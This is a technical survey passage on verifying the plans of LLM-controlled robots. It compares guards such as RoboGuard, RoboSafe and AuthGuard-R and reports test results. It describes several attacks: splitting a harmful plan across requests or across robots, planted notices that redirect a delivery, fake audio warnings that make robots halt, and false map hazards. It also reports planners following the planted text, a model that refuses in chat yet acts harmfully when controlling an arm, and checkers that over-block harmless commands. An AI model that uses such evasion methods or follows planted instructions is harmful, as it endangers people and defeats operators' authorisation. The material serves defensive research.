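RoboGuard's published algorithm returns its automaton to the start state for every new plan. Suppose a household robot used the same algorithm with the order rule, and two requests led to two plans:

First plan: `pick(phone)`

Second plan: `open(oven), place(oven), close(oven), turn_on(oven)`

The checker accepts both. The first plan never uses the oven, and the second never picks up the phone. As a single plan, the same five calls would break the rule. In general, if ππ′ is the plan π followed by the plan π′, then for an order rule φ

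π ⊨ φ and π′ ⊨ φ does not imply ππ′ ⊨ φ

Splitting a plan into parts can help an attacker only if the designer has added rules about combinations of calls. When the rules ban only single calls, a plan complies whenever each of its parts does.

A state rule catches the second plan if the map records that the robot is holding the phone. RoboGuard stopped the second half of the collision attack on the real Jackal in a similar way, because the map already included the person the robot had found during the first plan. But the Jackal's map only connects objects to the regions from which the robot can reach them. It doesn't record whether an object is in a gripper or inside another object, and a robot with an arm would need a map that records both.

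The designer could instead keep the automaton running and start each plan in the state where the last executed plan ended. This works until the root-of-trust model rewrites the specification, which it does when the map changes. The new formulas have a different automaton, and the old state means nothing in it. A more robust version stores the history h of all executed calls and tests

hπ ⊨ φ

with the current formula φ each time. An automaton reads even a long history quickly.

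This creates a problem with prohibitions. When a person walks into region 2, the root-of-trust model writes `G ¬goto(region_2)`. If the robot visited region 2 yesterday, its history already breaks that formula, and the checker would reject every plan from then on. The checker therefore has to apply order rules to the whole history and prohibitions only from the moment they take effect, so the designer must label each rule as an order rule or a prohibition.

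A history can also become outdated. If the robot puts a phone in the oven and a person takes it out, the robot's log will still show the phone inside. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, recommends that robots treat unconfirmed reports of what they have done as untrusted. It also recommends expiry dates and access control for stored memories. An expiry date limits the damage from old errors, but it would let an attacker get past a rule about the order of actions by waiting for the relevant memory to expire. For lasting hazards, it is better to check inside the oven again than to rely on a long log.

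### Harm split between robots

The two halves of a harmful plan can also go to different robots. Imagine a building with two exits and two delivery robots, each with a checker that lets it wait at an exit as long as the other exit is free. Both robots receive their plans while both exits are clear, and both plans pass. The robots then block both exits. The missing rule is

`G ¬(at(robot_1, exit_A) ∧ at(robot_2, exit_B))`

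together with the same formula for the opposite arrangement. A checker that receives only one robot's plan has no way to evaluate it.

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports the same gap in an earlier safety filter for the motion of a single robot. The filter had no predicate linking the movements of two robots, and changing its settings would not have been enough to add one. The paper's own system does link them. It is cautious, withholding motion in 60.2% of control cycles and overriding a proposal from the language model each time.

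A shared verifier is the natural remedy. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026), each robot can have its own language model, but one verifier receives all the planned paths ξ₁, ξ₂, … and requires

‖ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t)‖ ≥ d_min

for every pair of robots and every time t. This prevents the robots from colliding, whichever model planned their routes. It would not help with the exits, because two robots at opposite ends of a building are well beyond the minimum distance.

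To catch permitted steps that add up to harm, the verifier has to check the robots' tasks as well as their paths. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) did this for simulated assembly robots, using LTLf rules about delivery order and about which robots must not do something at the same time. In the smallest scenario, with two robots, three parts and two rules, a language model given the rules satisfied them 50% of the time. With the verifier and an average of 1.8 repairs, this rose to 92.5%, and verification took a tenth of a second. The study tested ordinary planning mistakes, which are easier to repair than the plans of a jailbroken model that keeps producing plans for the same harm.

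Timing adds to the work. Robots don't take turns, so two plans of ten steps each can interleave in

20! / (10! · 10!) = 184,756

ways, and a harmful state may occur in only a few of them. A verifier doesn't have to go through these one by one. It can keep track of how far each robot has got, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, and of the automaton states that each combination allows. But the number of combinations multiplies with every robot, and six robots with ten steps each already have about 1.8 million. Dantas and colleagues list the verification of several agents together among the field's open problems.

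*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a shared record of the mission. The system treats each language model output as a proposal and adds it to the record only if it passes a check against the recorded state and existing constraints. If every robot in the building uses the same record, this could catch harmful actions whose steps are spread over time as well as those divided between robots.

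A record of the robot's actions does not include what people do. A user can put a phone in the oven by hand and then ask the robot to preheat the oven. The robot only calls `turn_on(oven)`, which would not look suspicious even with a complete record of its actions. To detect the danger, the checker has to find out what is in the oven.

### How RoboSafe uses memory

RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot carries it out, using the current camera view and a memory of past actions. Its short-term memory holds what the robot has done under the current instruction. Its long-term memory holds earlier cases, each with the reasoning about whether an action was dangerous and the conditions used to test it.

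At the start of a task, a vision-language model reads the user's instruction and works out which rules about order apply. There are three types:

| Type | Requirement | Approximate formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Take the fork out of the microwave before turning it on | `(¬turn_on U take_out) ∨ G ¬turn_on` |
| Obligation | Turn the stove off within k steps of turning it on | `G (stove_on → F≤k stove_off)` |
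| Adjacency | Follow action a immediately with action b | `G (a → X b)` |

Here `F≤k` means "within k steps". An ordinary program checks these rules against the short-term memory. If the robot is about to break one, RoboSafe inserts the missing action, such as turning off the stove, and then the robot resumes its task.

A second check deals with the immediate situation. The model lists the objects in view and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. It then retrieves the three most similar cases from the long-term memory and writes conditions for the next action as Python code. If the code detects a hazard, RoboSafe blocks the action.

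The two checks did not do equally well in the developers' tests. *RoboSafe* reports that the rate of harm fell from 84% to 5% on tasks where the danger lay in the immediate situation. Long tasks, where safety depended on the order of several actions, needed the memory of past actions. On these, the share of safe plans rose from 10% to 37%. That was far better than the four other guardrails, none of which got above 16% with any planner, but the robots still failed to produce a safe plan for almost two thirds of these long tasks.

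An attacker could also exploit the short-term memory, which covers only the current instruction. If the robot picked up the phone under one instruction and used the oven under the next, the short-term memory would not hold both actions. The earlier run may remain in the long-term memory, but RoboSafe searches that memory for similar cases and does not use it to track where things are. The camera might make up for this while the phone is in view, but it could not see the phone behind a closed oven door unless the oven had a window and the light was on.

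Guards without memory depend entirely on the camera. *EMBGuard* (2026), the paper on one of the guard models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, defines the guard's input as one image and one proposed action. Such a guard may recognise a phone on an open oven shelf, but it has no record of what happened before the image was taken.

### Predicting what a plan will lead to

All the rules so far forbid something that a person or a model named in advance. A checker could instead predict a plan's outcome and judge that, which might catch harmful combinations of steps that nobody had listed.

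Current robot planners often skip this step even when they have the knowledge for it. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a frontier model that, when asked, refuses to put a knife in a basket that children take toys from. When the same model controls a robot arm, the same instruction makes the arm reach for the knife. In 15 trials across three household tasks of this kind, GPT-6 Astra never refused and completed the harmful task in four. The paper also cites a larger hardware test, in which GPT-6 Astra refused two of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60. It attributes the failures to the lack of a step in the control loop for assessing who might get hurt, and it adds a safety check there.

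A language model that predicts a plan's consequences doesn't need a list of hazards, but it is still acting as a judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed most of the unsafe runs in that role. Combining prediction with a formal check may work better. A language model could suggest dangerous outcomes for the current scene, and a program could then test whether the plan reaches any of them.

Predictions can also come from statistics. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues review, uses recorded runs of a robot to estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state. In a model of this type, the probability p(s) of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state s is 1 if s is itself unsafe. If the robot can still get from s to an unsafe state, it is

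p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′; otherwise it is 0. The checker can step in when p(s) exceeds a threshold, before any rule has been broken. In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the robot still completed 80% of its tasks. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms.

Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty in the driving result as very low because it comes from a single study. ProbGuard also needs recordings from the setting where the robot will work, and it has been tested in only two settings. These recordings pose a further problem for a defence against jailbreaks because they mostly show what ordinary users ask for. An attacker can ask for sequences that rarely occur in them, so the estimates of P(s → s′) for those sequences are based on little or no data.

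## Safe plans that nobody authorised, and forced stops

A safety specification describes what would be dangerous, not what the user asked for, so a plan can satisfy every rule and still be one that nobody wanted.

*AuthGuard-R*, from September 2026, describes a hospital delivery robot. An operator approves a mission to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, along the public corridor. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a new instruction and heads for Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or an attacker's work. In all three cases, the robot drives down a public corridor at normal speed without hitting anyone, but delivers the package to a station the operator did not approve.

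RoboGuard would probably accept this plan. The three rules that Ravichandran and colleagues gave it in their main tests concern privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, and a delivery to a nurse station breaks none of them. A fourth rule, "deliver only where the operator wants", wouldn't help, because the root-of-trust model never receives the operator's request and so has no way to identify Station 101 as the intended destination. A fixed ban such as `G ¬deliver(station_103)` would also block legitimate deliveries, such as medicine that somebody orders for Station 103 the next day.

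The plan is safe only in terms the specification can express. The robot's map does not record that a patient near Station 101 might go without the medicine.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, makes the same distinction. It records harm separately from authorisation and counts any action outside the user's authorisation as a violation, even if it does no harm. Some of its tests involve no attacker. For instance, the instruction may be vague about where to stop, or the permitted way to do a task may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

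*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a program to use its authority for them. Whoever put up the notice had no right to redirect the medicine, but the robot could take it anywhere. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a rule that what an agent reads during a task may supply facts the task needs, but may not add operations or targets that the user didn't authorise. Under this rule, the hospital robot could act on a notice that a corridor is blocked, but not on one that changes its destination.

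### How AuthGuard-R compares actions with a signed mission

AuthGuard-R enforces that rule with a digital signature:

1. A program turns the operator's request into a structured mission. It lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, limits such as a maximum speed, and an expiry time. A language model may draft these fields.
2. The operator reviews the mission and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then verify that the operator signed exactly this mission, and nobody without the key can change it unnoticed.
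3. The planner proposes an action. Another program converts it to a fixed format and labels each value with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor or the camera.
4. The authorisation gate, an ordinary program, verifies the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity. It then compares the action with the mission.
5. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is dangerous.

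The robot acts only if both gates accept. If Π(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission permits in state s at time t, the condition for an action a is

a ∈ Π(s, t) and safe(s, a)

In the hospital, the delivery to Station 103 fails the first half because the signed destination is Station 101, and text from the camera cannot change it. The robot can then ask the operator, who can sign a new mission if Station 101 really has closed.

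The mission is in effect an allowlist for one job, so it can be much narrower than a list covering everything the robot will ever do. It can also require more signatures for riskier actions. A trip down a public corridor might need only one operator's signature, while entering a restricted area might also need a supervisor's. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which the agent suggests an action and a separate layer decides whether the robot may carry it out at that moment.

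### What the theorem assumes

AuthGuard-R's main theorem concerns an attacker who controls the planner completely and knows the rules of both gates. The attacker wins if the authorisation gate accepts an action that no signed mission permits. The theorem bounds the probability of this:

P(win) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

The operator signs a hash of the mission, which is a short digital fingerprint, rather than the mission itself. A collision occurs when two different missions have the same hash. With modern cryptography, the probability of a collision is negligible.

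The proof considers two cases. If the operator never signed the mission, the attacker must have forged a signature or found a collision. If the operator did sign it, an action outside the mission fails the comparison.

The second case depends on the gate making the comparison correctly. The researchers also assume that nobody has stolen the operator's key or tampered with the gate, its clock or its records, that the fixed format describes what the robot will physically do, and that the robot knows where it is. If the robot's software places it in Room 101 while it is standing in Room 103, the gate will approve a delivery to the wrong room without contradicting the theorem.

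A further theorem guarantees that every action the robot carries out is authorised and safe, provided both gates are correct for their own rules. "Safe" has the same limited meaning here as in RoboGuard's theorem.

### The test on two planners

The researchers gave two language models robot missions along with planted text meant to change them in six ways, such as by substituting a different destination or object or raising a limit. The text appeared as writing in the camera's view, an audio transcript or a printed note. One version of the test used fixed texts, and in the other a second copy of the model rewrote the text after each response.

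| Planner | Planted text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

With the fixed texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed the destination but swapped the object in all ten trials. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, changed both every time. The planner therefore strongly affects how often the gate is needed.

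The gate's perfect score mainly confirms that the software works. Every one of the 109 actions differed from the signed mission in a field that the gate compares, so a correctly written gate should reject them all. The researchers used no simulator or robot, so they didn't test the harder assumptions, such as that the robot knows which room it is in.

They also wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe by design. A simple safety gate, which was not RoboGuard, accepted all 11. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all 11 and still accepted all seven legitimate actions. That result is consistent with the system wrongly rejecting up to 35% of legitimate actions, so there is little evidence yet on how often AuthGuard-R would do so.

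### What a signature cannot do

In RoboPAIR, the attacker is the user. If the same person signs the robot's missions, they can sign a harmful one, and only the safety gate can block it. The signature helps when the person talking to the robot is someone else, such as a hospital visitor who can speak to it but has no signing key.

A broad mission also leaves an attacker many options. If the operator signs "deliver to any nurse station on this floor", the planted notice works again. Narrow missions suit deliveries, where the operator knows the object and destination in advance. They are much less suitable for a search robot, because nobody can list the rooms of a building the robot has yet to map.

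The operator can also leave a condition out of the mission. In an early trial, the mission didn't require a low battery for returning to base, so the gate allowed a return that it should have rejected. After the researchers added this condition, the gate rejected the same action.

An authorised request can still be unsafe. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an extra errand that is ordinary in itself can lead a humanoid robot into a position where its collision-avoidance software can no longer prevent a collision.

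### A model that stops itself

An attacker may only want the robot to stop working. In April 2026, *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this with short phrases that resemble safety warnings, such as an order to stop or a report of a motor fault. An attacker could play them from a cheap speaker near the robot. The phrases contain no harmful request for the model to refuse, and the model halts because it treats the warning as real.

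The researchers simulated a home robot using four vision-language models, all among the smaller models in their families. At each decision, the model received an image of a room, its current task and a transcript of the microphone audio. The table covers the five most effective phrases, used one at a time. "Disrupted" includes halting, calling a person for no reason, and acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

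| Model | Halted, no defence | Halted, told to ignore audio | Disrupted, told to ignore audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 10% | 98% |

Telling the models to ignore audio greatly reduced the halts for three of the four. But Qwen3-VL then spent most of its turns acknowledging the warnings, which delays the task just as effectively. It often did this without an attack too, but the attack raised the rate by about 32 percentage points. With the instruction, all four models also responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal tested seven versions of the instructions and found none that let the models reliably distinguish planted warnings from real ones.

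Three different warnings caused more halts than the same warning repeated three times. Gemini 3 Flash halted 98% of the time after three different warnings and 80% after a repeated one. For InternVL3.5, the figures were 79% and 29%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though they may all come from one speaker.

The weakness doesn't seem to come from safety training alone. Across all phrases and instructions, a version of Qwen3-VL with that training largely removed halted 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the original.

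A plan checker doesn't prevent this attack, because standing still breaks no prohibition. A designer could add a rule that requires progress, such as

`F deliver(package, station_101)`

The checker would then reject a plan that only stops the robot, but rejecting the plan doesn't make the robot move. Control synthesis could use the formulas to compute a delivery plan without the planner. The robot would then also continue its delivery when the warning was true, unless the specification included what to do in a fire.

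Models that produce no plan have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues list FreezeVLA, an attack that makes a vision-language-action model stop acting, and point out that a robot's failure to act at a critical moment can matter as much as a dangerous action.

### A checker that rejects harmless plans

A checker can also stop a robot whose planner is working properly. Suppose an attacker adds a nonexistent person to the lab on the robot's map. The root-of-trust model then generates the rule `G ¬goto(lab)` (never go to the lab), and the checker rejects every plan to go there, including one to check whether the microscope is still on. The user can't fix this by rewording the request. RoboGuard's evaluation did not include such an attack.

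Attacks of this kind have worked on guards that are language models. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used a planted text of about 30 characters to make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of users' requests. The attack required access to the guard's internals. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes harmless-looking images that set off false alarms in guards that process images, and warns that frustrated users may switch the guard off. An attacker can also delay the verdict instead of changing it. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), planted text makes a guard reason at such length that the agent waiting for its approval gets nothing done.

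Planted text on the map might slow RoboGuard's root-of-trust model in the same way, which would hold up every plan that needs new formulas.

A robot stopped by its own model looks the same to an observer as one stopped by an over-strict checker, but the two need different repairs. For the first, Steinberg and Gal recommend authenticating audio before it reaches the model, for example by checking the speaker's voice. For the second, the false hazard has to be removed from the map, which requires a second sensor or a person to check the location. The checker makes the cause easier to find because it can report which formula the plan broke. For example, an operator who reads `G ¬goto(lab)` knows to look in the lab.

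### What it costs to reject a plan

Checkers also reject harmless plans when there is no attack. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, using 83 safe and 100 unsafe commands. They compared their system, SafeGate, with RoboGuard, SELP (an earlier planner that follows formal constraints), and two language models acting as judges.

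| System | Safe commands blocked | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 of 83 | 0 of 100 |
| SELP | 12 of 83 | 26 of 100 |
| RoboGuard | 21 of 83 | 39 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 40 of 83 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 of 83 | 0 of 100 |

RoboGuard blocked a quarter of the safe commands in this comparison. It had allowed all ten safe tasks in its own developers' tests, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a 25% block rate. The comparison may also be unfair to RoboGuard, because SafeGate's developers assembled the commands and gave RoboGuard a written description of each scene instead of a robot-built map.

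"Blocked" includes requests for clarification, which account for all 40 of GPT-4o's blocked commands. A question inconveniences the user less than a refusal, and it is the right response when the robot doesn't know what is in the bottle it has to deliver. But a robot that asks about half of its ordinary errands would soon annoy people.

SafeGate also monitors the robot while it works. After one violation it blocks every later action, so a jailbroken planner can't override the stop. But one false reading also ends the job, and may leave the robot unable to move out of a doorway.

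### When stopping is dangerous

A forced stop can be dangerous, depending on where the robot is and what it is doing. A wheeled robot that stops in an empty corridor usually does no harm, but it could also stop in front of a fire exit, and a robot arm could stop while holding a pan of hot oil. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that a robot that stalls or acts late can collide with something or drop what it is carrying. Bao and colleagues point out that a humanoid can fall while trying to recover.

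Driverless cars have already had this problem on public roads. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and stranded passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, in Fortune). According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online reported that some hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic. An attacker who could trigger such stops would put people in the same position, although this incident was neither an attack nor a failure of a language-model planner. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, called on developers to deal with driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

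When a checker rejects a plan, the robot therefore needs a better option than freezing. AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions whenever something is missing or out of date, but its design allows for a few emergency actions that the operator has approved in advance. The robot might release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe place or call for help.

Emergency actions need conditions of their own, or an attacker could use a false alarm to send the robot home from every delivery. For the return to base, the condition might be

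`G (goto(base) → battery_low ∨ delivery_done)`

The robot should take `battery_low` from its battery sensor and `delivery_done` from its own record of the delivery. If the planner could set either one, a planted notice could still stop the delivery.
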